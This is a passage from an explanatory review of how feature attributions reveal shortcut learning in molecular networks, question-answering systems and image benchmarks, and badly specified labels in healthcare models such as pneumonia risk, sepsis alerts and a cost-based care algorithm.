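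The researchers trained a graph convolution network and a message passing neural network (MPNN) on each dataset. Both represent a molecule as a set of atoms and pairs of atoms. The networks start with a few numbers describing each atom, update them layer by layer using information from other atoms, and combine the results into a probability that the molecule binds.

They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, using a blank molecule as the baseline (every atom and pair feature set to zero). A network won't necessarily give a neutral prediction for such an input, so they trained it to. Each batch of 99 training examples had 33 real molecules, 33 blanks labelled as binding and 33 blanks labelled as not binding. With these contradictory labels, the best prediction for a blank is 0.5. By completeness, the scores for a molecule predicted at 0.97 then add up to 0.47, and those for a molecule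 predicted at 0.02 add up to −0.48. If the baseline prediction had been near 0, the scores for a non-binder would have added up to almost 0.

### Scoring the attributions

Attribution-AUC measures how well the scores pick out the atoms in the rule. It is the probability that a random atom from the rule's fragments scores higher than a random other atom in the same molecule. For one molecule under the rule "phenyl", the eight highest scores were 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. The six ring atoms had the top six scores, so the attribution-AUC was 1.0. If the molecule had ten other atoms and one of them had scored 0.20, that atom would have outranked three of the ring atoms. Then 3 of the 60 pairs would have been in the wrong order, and the attribution-AUC would have been 0.95.

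If a fragment must be absent, the calculation reverses the signs, because the fragment's atoms should count against binding. If several answers would be correct, as when a molecule has two phenyl rings, it uses the one with the highest result, which makes the measure fairly generous. The measure also depends only on the order of the scores, so a ring atom at 0.07 and an irrelevant atom at 0.03 count as perfectly separated.

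The next table gives results for seven of the 16 rules. "Held-out" is the model AUC on the ordinary held-out set. "Edited" is the model AUC on a much harder test set that McCloskey and colleagues added for the journal version. They made up to two changes to each held-out molecule, adding or removing an atom or a bond in nearly every chemically permitted way. The resulting set is about 5,000 times larger than the held-out set. Each cell gives the graph convolution network's result first and the MPNN's second.

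| Rule | Held-out | Edited | Attribution-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 1.000 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| No primary amine | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.995 / 0.944 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.993 / 0.978 | 0.89 / 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.77 / 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 / 0.990 | 0.992 / 0.915 | 0.70 / 0.60 |
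| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 / 0.940 | 0.947 / 0.869 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| Unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.975 / 0.812 | 0.76 / 0.62 |

Both networks were nearly perfect on almost every ordinary test set. Their attributions were also nearly perfect for single-fragment rules, but got worse as the rules combined more fragments. On the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", the graph convolution network had a model AUC of 0.995 but an attribution-AUC of only 0.70.

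### Molecules that obey the rule and fool the network

A low attribution-AUC with a high model AUC could mean that the network learned a different rule, or that it learned the right rule but the attributions describe it wrongly. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules at the atoms with misplaced scores, much as Taly and others had altered questions given to question-answering systems.

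One molecule that satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule had a predicted probability of 0.97, but several irrelevant atoms in its rings had high attribution scores. The researchers changed those atoms and inserted a carbon to move the amine away from them. The molecule still contained all three fragments, but its predicted probability fell to 0.20.

The other example comes from the rule about fluoride, alkane, amine and alcohol. The network again predicted 0.97, with a misplaced attribution score on the carbon of a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). When the researchers changed the double bond to a single one, the prediction fell to 0.018, although the molecule still obeyed the rule. This edit is harder to interpret because it normally turns the carbonyl into an alcohol, which the rule allows only alongside a primary amine. The network may have mishandled that exception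 instead of relying on the carbonyl.

The correct labels are known, so both predictions are wrong whether or not Integrated Gradients is reliable. McCloskey and colleagues tried a few edits by hand and found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution-AUC. They concluded that the networks had not learned those rules. They also treat the failures as confirmation that the attributions were faithful, but this conclusion is less secure without a control, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues used. Edits of the same size at low-scoring atoms, or for the rules with high attribution-AUCs, might also have fooled the networks.

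Across all 16 rules, attribution-AUC correlates only moderately with AUC on the edited molecules, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for the graph convolution network and 0.4 for the MPNN. The MPNN scored 0.999 on edited molecules for "fluoride and carbonyl" despite an attribution-AUC of 0.61, and a lower 0.944 for "no primary amine" despite a perfect attribution-AUC. An average over so many edits can hide rare failures, and McCloskey and colleagues argue that attributions are useful precisely because they help an auditor find them. That seems right, but these results suggest that attribution-AUC is a poor estimate of how often the network will fail.

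Edits also need to produce chemically valid molecules. According to the preprint, deleting an atom can leave an impossible molecule, and that alone might change the prediction. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) proposes replacing the fragment with a plausible alternative from a generative model.

### A test for a real dataset

With real data nobody knows the true binding rule, so there is nothing to compare the attributions with. McCloskey and colleagues suggest borrowing the molecules and discarding their labels:

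1. Write a hypothesis about binding as a rule, such as "these two fragments must be present".
2. Relabel every molecule in the dataset according to the rule.
3. Train a network on the new labels and check its AUC on held-out molecules.
4. Compute attributions for the held-out molecules and compare them with the rule.
5. If the attributions pick out the right fragments, the dataset and network together can probably support learning the rule. If they don't, simplify or regularise the network, add data, or do both.

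Passing the test shows only that this kind of network could learn the rule from these molecules if the labels were perfect; it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. A failure is more informative about dataset adequacy, because real labels are noisier and real binding is probably more complicated.

The researchers applied the test to ADRB2, a receptor that many asthma drugs act on. The molecules came from DUD-E, a standard benchmark that combines known binders with decoys (molecules presumed not to bind). They hypothesised that binding requires a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to an ionised secondary amine. Under this rule, 934 molecules were positive and 14,290 negative. The graph convolution network had a model AUC of 1.0 on held-out molecules and an attribution-AUC of 0.11.

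The attribution maps consistently highlighted only the ionised amine. A small change to one positive molecule confirmed that something was wrong, because the molecule no longer satisfied the rule but the network's predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

The 0.11 is puzzling because it means that the rule's atoms usually ranked near the bottom. If the network had merely ignored the benzene ring, the ring's atoms should have ranked around the middle. Part of the reason may be which molecules were averaged. For the 16 invented rules, the average covered every held-out molecule, and if the same was true here, about 94% of the molecules averaged were negatives. It isn't obvious how high the ring should score in a molecule that has the ring but lacks the amine.

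The most likely gap is a shortage of molecules that have the amine chain but no benzene ring. Unlike the 16 invented datasets, this one was not balanced. If nearly every molecule with the chain also has a ring, a network can ignore the ring and lose almost no accuracy. An auditor can check this without training a network, by counting how many of the 15,224 molecules have both fragments, only the chain, only the ring, or neither. Attributions are more useful when the network relies on a fragment outside the hypothesis, because the auditor wouldn't have known to count it.

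### Why the held-out test set misses the gap

Chemists choose which molecules to make and test based on habit and expertise, so some combinations of fragments may be missing from a dataset entirely. If no molecule in the dataset has the amine chain without the ring, none in the held-out set does either, and the rule "amine chain" gets exactly the same test score as the full rule. Even if the dataset has a few such molecules, the held-out set may miss them. If one molecule in 10,000 distinguished the two rules, a held-out set of about 1,500 molecules, like the one for ADRB2, would contain none of them 86% of the time.

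McCloskey's balancing removed this problem for the fragments named in each rule, but not for the structure around them. A dataset can have equal numbers of all eight combinations but few molecules with the amine far from a ring.

Stricter splits don't necessarily help either. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) used ChEMBL, a public database of measurements from the chemistry literature, to train a model to predict which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule. Its top five guesses included a correct author 60% of the time. A second model predicted biological activity from only those author probabilities and the protein's identity. Its AUC was 0.652, against 0.656 for a model that used the molecule's structure, even though no core scaffold appeared in both the training and test sets.

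This shows that a scaffold split leaves the habits of particular laboratories in both the training and test sets. It doesn't prove that the structural model identifies authors, because the author probabilities came from the structure, and simple models could recover much of the structural description from those probabilities. Blevins and Quigley recommend splits that also separate authors, and a comparison with a model given only the source.

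### Is the fault in the data, the network or the attributions?

Experiments that change the data while keeping the rule give the clearest evidence that the data can be at fault. In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) started with 600 molecules that satisfied a three-fragment rule and 600 that didn't, without McCloskey's balancing. Under the rule "benzene, alkyne and hydroxyl", benzene wasn't among the 20 features most correlated with activity, and the attributions often missed it. They then added inactive molecules that had some of the required fragments but not all. After this change, the attributions missed fewer relevant atoms but still highlighted irrelevant ones.

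Many of the irrelevant atoms belonged to ethers, which often occur with benzene and alkyne groups in ZINC12 and so were also correlated with activity. When attributions include an irrelevant fragment like this, the dataset may need active molecules without it and inactive molecules with it. When attributions omit a required fragment, the dataset may need inactive molecules that lack only that fragment. Sundar and Colwell tested only the second remedy, which they call "necessary but not sufficient".

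Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023), in *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, applied the same labelling rule to molecules from different sources. They surrounded each molecule with an invented protein, a scatter of points that could each form a hydrogen bond. A molecule was labelled as binding if a matching atom lay within 4 Å of a point (an ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). With molecules from ZINC, a model without access to the protein was right 52% of the time, so the molecules alone contained almost no information about the label. With molecules from DUD-E, arranged so that the invented labels matched the real ones, the same kind of model was right at least 97% of the time on balanced data.

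The researchers trained other models on molecule and protein together, then measured attribution-AUC on a separate set by deleting one atom at a time. A random forest that registered contacts within 5 Å scored 0.78 after training on ZINC, but only 0.56 after training on molecules for two of the DUD-E proteins. The biased molecules gave the model an easier way to get the answer. But about half of the ZINC examples were active, compared with 2% to 7% of the DUD-E examples, so a shortage of positives may explain some of the drop.

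The choice of model also matters. When Hadfield and colleagues set the forest's cutoff to 4 Å, matching the rule, attribution-AUC fell only from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.86 on the DUD-E molecules. In McCloskey's results for "naphthalene and no primary amine", two networks trained on the same data had attribution-AUCs of 0.89 and 0.77. A failed test therefore applies to the dataset and model together, and it would be worth repeating with another model design before anyone pays for new experiments.

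Recent work has made the third possibility, a fault in the attribution method, much easier to study. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights of 14 message passing networks by hand so that each detects one molecular fragment. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules, and because they were never trained, they could not have learned a shortcut. Integrated Gradients ranked all the relevant atoms above all the others for 11 of the 14 fragments. With a different final step in the networks, which left every classification unchanged, it did so for only one fragment.

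Some of the errors come from the path between the baseline and the molecule. In one case, a carbon outside the fragment had no effect on the final prediction, but it did affect the network's output partway along the path, when the atoms were partly "switched on". Integrated Gradients added up those effects and ranked the carbon above some of the fragment's own atoms. Matuszek and colleagues then rebuilt one network to pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Its predictions on real molecules stayed the same, but the attributions spread over the whole molecule, which an auditor could have mistaken for a sign of a gap in the data. The researchers stress that hand-built networks can't show how common such errors are in trained ones.

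Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, tested trained networks using 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL and seven tasks with known rules, such as finding a halogen or an indole (a particular pair of fused rings). Their best network seemed to have learned most of the rules. When they replaced the indole's atoms with carbon, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 99.3% to 8.6%. The network also found indoles almost perfectly in random assemblies of atoms, where ordinary chemical correlations don't hold.

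Even so, Integrated Gradients had an average attribution-AUC of 0.85 over the seven tasks. In about 61% of molecules without the pattern, it gave at least one atom an outlying score, though no atom should stand out. Proszewska and colleagues can't rule out that the network also used other cues. But a score around 0.85 on a similar task is weak evidence of missing data. McCloskey's 0.70 is more worrying, and the failed edits are more worrying still.

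Researchers often omit these checks when they interpret real measurements. *What Molecular Structure Cannot Tell Us* (2026) reports that a toxicity model focused on aspirin's ring instead of the carboxyl group that matters for the effect in question, and links this to a confounded training set. The explanation may be correct, but the attribution maps came from GNNExplainer, which did little better than chance on most of the hand-built networks in *WOMBAT*. The case would be stronger if researchers counted how often the ring and the carboxyl group occur separately in the training data, then changed each in turn and measured the effect on the prediction.

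## Can attributions show that a model ignores the question it is asked?

In the chemistry experiments, a network could ignore a required fragment because too few molecules showed that it mattered. Question-answering networks can ignore most of the question for much the same reason. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used Integrated Gradients to look for this in three systems, which answered questions about photographs, tables and passages of text respectively. Hundreds of thousands of questions are too many to check by hand, but this kind of audit needs no specialist, because anyone can tell which words in a question ought to matter.

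The system that answers questions about photographs picks one of 3,000 common answers. It was 61.1% accurate on the validation set of VQA 1.0, a visual question answering benchmark with 614,163 questions that crowd workers wrote about 204,721 photographs. Mudrakarta and colleagues kept the photograph and blanked out the question for the attribution baseline, so the word scores divide up only the change in the system's output that the question causes.

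One question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the network correctly answered "very". Only a few words had high attribution scores, among them "how" and "bricks". The network still answered "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking. Across the dataset, generic words such as "what" and "there" often had the highest scores, while informative nouns often had very low ones.

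Attributions computed against an empty-question baseline are poorly suited to finding the cases in which the question matters least. If the network gives the same answer to a blank question, there may be little change in its output to divide among the question's words, and the scores may mean little. The researchers excluded these cases for that reason, so finding them takes a different test.

### The word-deletion test

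Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often they had the top attribution score in a question. They then deleted all but the first $k$ words on the list from every question and measured accuracy for $k$ from 0 to 5,305. With $k = 1$, the only word left was "color", so "What color is the bus?" became "color" and "How many dogs are there?" became blank. The network still kept more than half of its original accuracy. With every question blank, it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, or about 27% in absolute terms.

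The next five words were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers suspect that the network uses such words to work out the type of answer, then uses the image to choose an answer of that type. They take the blank-question result as a sign that the network relies largely on the image.

That last step doesn't follow. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question in the same benchmark scores 27.4%, so the network could have reached 27% without using the photograph or the question. In VQA 1.0, the question was more useful than the picture for predicting the answer, and a model trained on the questions alone scored 48.2% in the same paper.

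The same problem affects a follow-up study on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) reports that a model called Pythia had an accuracy of 53% on normal questions and 35.4% on blank ones. But the correct answer to many VizWiz questions is "unanswerable". One misleading prefix made Pythia give that answer 97% of the time, and its accuracy was still 38.2%. An auditor should therefore compare a model's accuracy on blank questions with that of the best constant answer before interpreting it.

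Replacing words gives better evidence than deleting them all. Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had low attribution scores, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The network kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, averaged over ten such nouns. However, they ran no control with high-scoring nouns. Also, a question about the color of a tweet has no right answer, so repeating the old answer isn't clearly an error.

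In the prefix test, the researchers put phrases made of high-scoring generic words in front of the questions: "in not a lot of words", "in not many words" and "what is the answer to". Each cut accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%, and only 19% of answers stayed correct with all three. Three control phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", left 46.9% correct. The attributions had evidently identified words that drive the answers.

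Besides ignoring important words in a question, a model can be misled by irrelevant ones. In one of Halbe's examples, a model answered "yellow" to a question about the color of a fruit, but answered "1" when the question began with "in not many words". The word "many" had made the model treat it as a counting question.

### Right answers from the first row

The table system, Neural Programmer, converts a question into a short program of four operations on the table. Its validation accuracy was 33.5% on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions about Wikipedia tables. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it dropped the last row, took the first remaining row and printed the nation. The answer was correct only because the table listed nations in order of gold medals. In the attributions, "gold" counted strongly towards the "first row" operation (0.98) and "most"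 counted against it (−0.62). With the question blanked out, the network would have selected "max", the operation the question calls for.

Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the same network on perturbed versions of the tables to see how often row order helped. Accuracy fell by almost a third, to 23%. Even without a question, the network produced a default program for each table. On medal tables, this program tended to drop the last row, perhaps because such tables often end with a total. If the table had no total, the program dropped a real country.

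Neural Programmer was even more sensitive to irrelevant phrases than the photograph system. When four of them were added before or after the question, only 3.3% of answers were correct in every version. Just two of the four cut accuracy to 5.6%, while accuracy with two control phrases was 27.1%.

For the text passages, the researchers used 1,000 cases in which someone had added a misleading sentence to the passage. The sentence fooled the system in 37% of the cases where it lacked a noun or adjective that had a high attribution score in the question, and in 60% of the others. So the attributions helped predict which attacks would fail, although the attacks were designed without them.

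### What the benchmark requires

The stated task in WikiTableQuestions is to answer a question from a table. But when the table is sorted by gold medals, a model that takes the first row scores as well as one that finds the largest number of gold medals, so the task is underspecified.

More generally, if a model that never receives the question scores nearly as well as one that does, doing well on the benchmark doesn't require reading the question. A low score is weaker evidence that the question is needed, because this model may handle blanks poorly, and another model trained on the remaining input might do well. A high score also doesn't prove that a model given the whole input ignores the question. Proving that requires an intervention on the model itself, such as the subject swap.

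Dataset builders can repair this by adding examples that make the shortcut fail. Goyal and colleagues did this for questions that a model could answer without the image. In VQA 1.0, "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" was correct for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a" because people tend to ask about things they can see. For each question, crowd workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one in which the question still made sense but had a different answer. VQA 2.0 includes the question with both photographs. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both, so it must get at least one wrong.

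The accuracy of the model trained only on questions fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. It didn't fall further partly because the pairing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of questions (photographs of bananas that aren't yellow are hard to find, for example), and in about 9% of cases the new answer was the same as the old one. The pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs for which a model answers both halves correctly. One model that used the images scored only 13.5%, or 17.7% after retraining on the balanced data.

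These pairs keep the question the same and change the picture, so they do nothing about a model that ignores the question. For that, the same picture needs two questions with different answers. *NaturalBench* (2024) combines the two designs. Each item has two images and two questions, arranged like this invented example:

| | Dog asleep indoors | Dog awake outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog asleep? | Yes | No |
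| Is the dog outdoors? | No | Yes |

A model that ignores the images gives the same answer across each row, so it gets half of the individual answers right but never a whole row. A model that ignores the questions gives the same answer down each column, so it also gets half right but never a whole column. Random guessing would get a given row or column right a quarter of the time. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) explains that the benchmark also counts how often a model gets a whole row, a whole column or all four answers right. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) builds items of this kind from an existing benchmark without new annotation.

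### Current benchmarks without the question or the image

Few recent benchmarks have such pairs, and many remain partly solvable without the intended input. The closest modern equivalent of the blank-question test comes from Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, which introduces 2,366 questions about images connected with Polish language and culture. These are the accuracies of their best model, Qwen3.5-397B, in percent:

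| Question format | Full input | No question | No image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 | 0.4 |
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 51.5 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| Open-ended | 64.5 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 0.0 |

(Chance is so low for multiple choice because a model must pick the right option in every rotation of the list.)

Multiple-choice items can nearly be answered from the image and the options alone, although Kołos and colleagues tested them with the question hidden while writing the items and revised the easiest. The other two formats do require the question, so the flaw lies in the options rather than the subject matter.

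Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that answering correctly without seeing the question is often not a flaw. They gave language models only the answer options from text benchmarks and read the models' written reasoning, which often included attempts to reconstruct the missing question. On a school science test, the reconstructed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Reconstructing the question probably requires some knowledge of science. But the benchmark still doesn't test whether the model uses the question it is given, which matters when a user asks something unexpected about the same picture.

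A model can sometimes pick the correct option without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on only the options. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, where chance was 10%. This shows that correct options differ systematically from wrong ones, though a model that receives the full input does not necessarily use the difference.

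Removing only the image leaves a model even more information to use. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of 18 image benchmarks. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a diagram benchmark, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. The researchers discarded 40.7% of the 23,250 items as answerable without the image.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) reports that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. That ratio doesn't correct for guessing. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and about 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy but only 45% of its margin over chance. In the paper's most striking result, which doesn't have this weakness, a small text-only model trained on questions and answers about chest X-rays beat radiologists on held-out questions,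 even though the radiologists could see the images.

Video benchmarks have similar problems. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports accuracy well above chance without the video on all six benchmarks tested. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit of 115 benchmarks, found 35 on which a method given no frames came within five percentage points of a model given the video. On some of these 35, the model with the video was also close to chance, so the benchmark may be too hard for the model rather than too easy to answer without the video. Gaps this small occurred on 19% of benchmarks released through 2024 and 34% of later ones, but the older group had only 26 benchmarks, so the rise could be due to chance.

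Benchmarks can be made hard to answer without their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 9% on a new benchmark when they were not given the images. But *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025) examined 23 benchmarks and found that some could still be answered from the image without the question, even though their designers had concentrated on removing text-only shortcuts.

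Another remedy is to drop the answer options, but the score then depends on how the free answers are graded. On the video benchmark EgoSchema, Piercy and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell from 80.6% with options to 22.6% or 30.2% without them, depending on which language model did the grading. When another model matched the same free answers to the original options, 73.9% were correct. Much of the apparent drop may therefore come from strict grading, although matching can also cause a vague answer to be marked correct.

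Before choosing a repair, a designer needs to know why the blind score is high. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a text-only model on four-fifths of a test set, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth held out until every question has a score. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning from video, this training raised the score by 17.9 points, so the questions contain patterns that a model can learn. On MMMU, the training made almost no difference, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, which suggests that it could answer many of them from its earlier training.

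Attributions are useful again here because the blind score doesn't show what the pattern is. Brown and colleagues also trained a simpler model on hand-made features of the VSI-Bench questions. For questions about an object's size, almost all of the feature importance (0.968 out of 1) fell on the average size for that type of object. Dishwashers, for example, hardly vary in size, so a designer can drop the dishwasher questions or find objects that vary more.

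## Can attributions show that the label or the task is badly specified?

In some datasets, the label records something other than what the model's users need to know. A model can then predict the label very well and still lead to harmful decisions. This problem differs from that of a benchmark that a model can answer without reading the question, where the answers are still correct.

### Deaths that treatment prevented

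*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

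The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to an account from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia had probably been admitted straight to hospital or even intensive care. Caruana and colleagues explain that this treatment worked so well that asthmatics were less likely to die than patients in general.

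The label was accurate, but it recorded whether patients died after the care they received. A model trained on it estimates $P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{usual care for } x)$, where $x$ is the patient's features. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs $P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{sent home})$. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 20% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients would die at home, that intensive care cuts the asthmatics' figure to 5%, and that ordinary hospital care cuts the others' to 8%. The recorded death rates are then 5% and 8%. A model that reproduces these rates exactly makes asthmatics look safer to send home, although their risk of dying at home is twice as high.

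Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias and argues that it persists however good the data are. In the example, the figures would still be 5% and 8% in another million records from the same hospitals and in a held-out test set.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on the records of 9,847 of the project's patients. It has the form

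$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of death, each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and the $f_{ij}$ cover a few pairs of features. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so its value for a given patient is already an attribution, measured against the average patient. (Without the pairs, the usual form of SHAP would give the same numbers.) The asthma term lowers the predicted risk, just as the old rule did.

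The attribution here is certainly faithful, but the same negative score could mean that asthma protects patients, that someone coded the column backwards, or that asthmatics get better treatment. Choosing between these explanations required the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics. Their explanation, better treatment, is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because none of the dataset's 46 features records intensive care.

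The asthma score was also unusually easy to question, because it had the wrong sign. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too. They suspect the same cause, which the original project had not noticed. The problem would be even harder to notice if the score had the right sign. Suppose another condition also doubles the risk of dying at home, to 20%, but treatment cuts it only to 9%. The recorded death rate is then 9%, against 8% for other patients, so the condition gets a small positive score. Reviewers would have little reason to question that score, although it badly understates the danger of sending these patients home.

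The 1990s team could have repaired the neural network, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing the weight. The new weight has to come from medical judgement, because the records don't show how asthmatics fare without hospital care.

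### Inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion

The transparent pneumonia model also gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy. The blank entry therefore reflects a doctor's judgement, which the model can use only if it runs after the examination.

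This matters for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment reduces deaths, so an alert is most useful before doctors suspect sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used in American hospitals, computes a risk score every 20 minutes from the patient's electronic record. Its inputs include antibiotics, which is a form of target leakage because doctors may order them when they already suspect sepsis.

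*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The researchers noted when each patient met the formal criteria for sepsis and when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers took the model's highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

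| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so an alert before treatment was correct about as often as an alert for a randomly chosen patient would be. Kamran and colleagues conclude that most of the model's apparent ability came from predictions made after clinicians had recognised the sepsis.

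That conclusion seems right, but leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the Epic model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. The record also contains less information early in a stay. The researchers built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop might have happened without leakage. The scoring could also have contributed. The paper gives treatment times only for patients with sepsis. If the researchers scored the other patients over their whole stay (a median of 86 hours), those patients had much longer to reach a high maximum score, which would lower both models' AUCs.

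Kamran and colleagues used timestamps, not attributions, to find the problem, and attributions alone might well not have revealed it. A positive score for antibiotics looks medically sensible because patients who receive them are more likely to have sepsis. That is true at other hospitals too, so testing the model elsewhere might not reveal the fault, as with the chest drains. An attribution score normally doesn't include when a value entered the record or when a clinician needs the prediction.

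Leakage is easier to spot when the feature looks out of place. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A reviewer who saw an attribution map highlighting the ink would ask why it was there.

Treatments can also be legitimate inputs. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. For one patient with a predicted probability of 0.93, the six largest contributions all came from drugs given during the last visit, including several for chemotherapy. These inputs are not leakage, because the hospital needs the prediction at discharge, when the drugs are already in the record.

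An auditor with access to a sepsis model could use timestamps to total its attributions for clinicians' orders and for vital signs separately in each hour. These totals would show whether the orders begin to outweigh the vital signs once treatment starts. The auditor could then run the model on the same patients with the orders removed to test how much the alerts depend on them.

Epic disputes the practical importance of the Michigan result. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The Michigan scores come from a single medical centre between 2018 and 2020, and Epic has since released a new version, according to the same publication's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. But that article describes another study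 in which the model appeared to predict sepsis long after clinicians had acted.

### Cost in place of health

The timestamp on the antibiotics could expose that problem. A proxy label can lead the model to predict the wrong quantity even when every input is legitimate and available on time.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. This care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm's label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

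The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted its label, cost, about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Both results are possible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport and time off work, and differences in how doctors and patients interact, contribute to this gap. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

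Attributions would probably have looked sensible. The inputs were insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, and they left out race. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model predicts next year's cost as $3,000 for each chronic condition plus half of last year's cost. Two patients each have four conditions, but one cost $10,000 last year and the other, who had more trouble getting appointments, cost $6,400. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

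| | Chronic conditions | Last year's cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with easier access | $12,000 | $5,000 | $17,000 |
| Patient with harder access | $12,000 | $3,200 | $15,200 |

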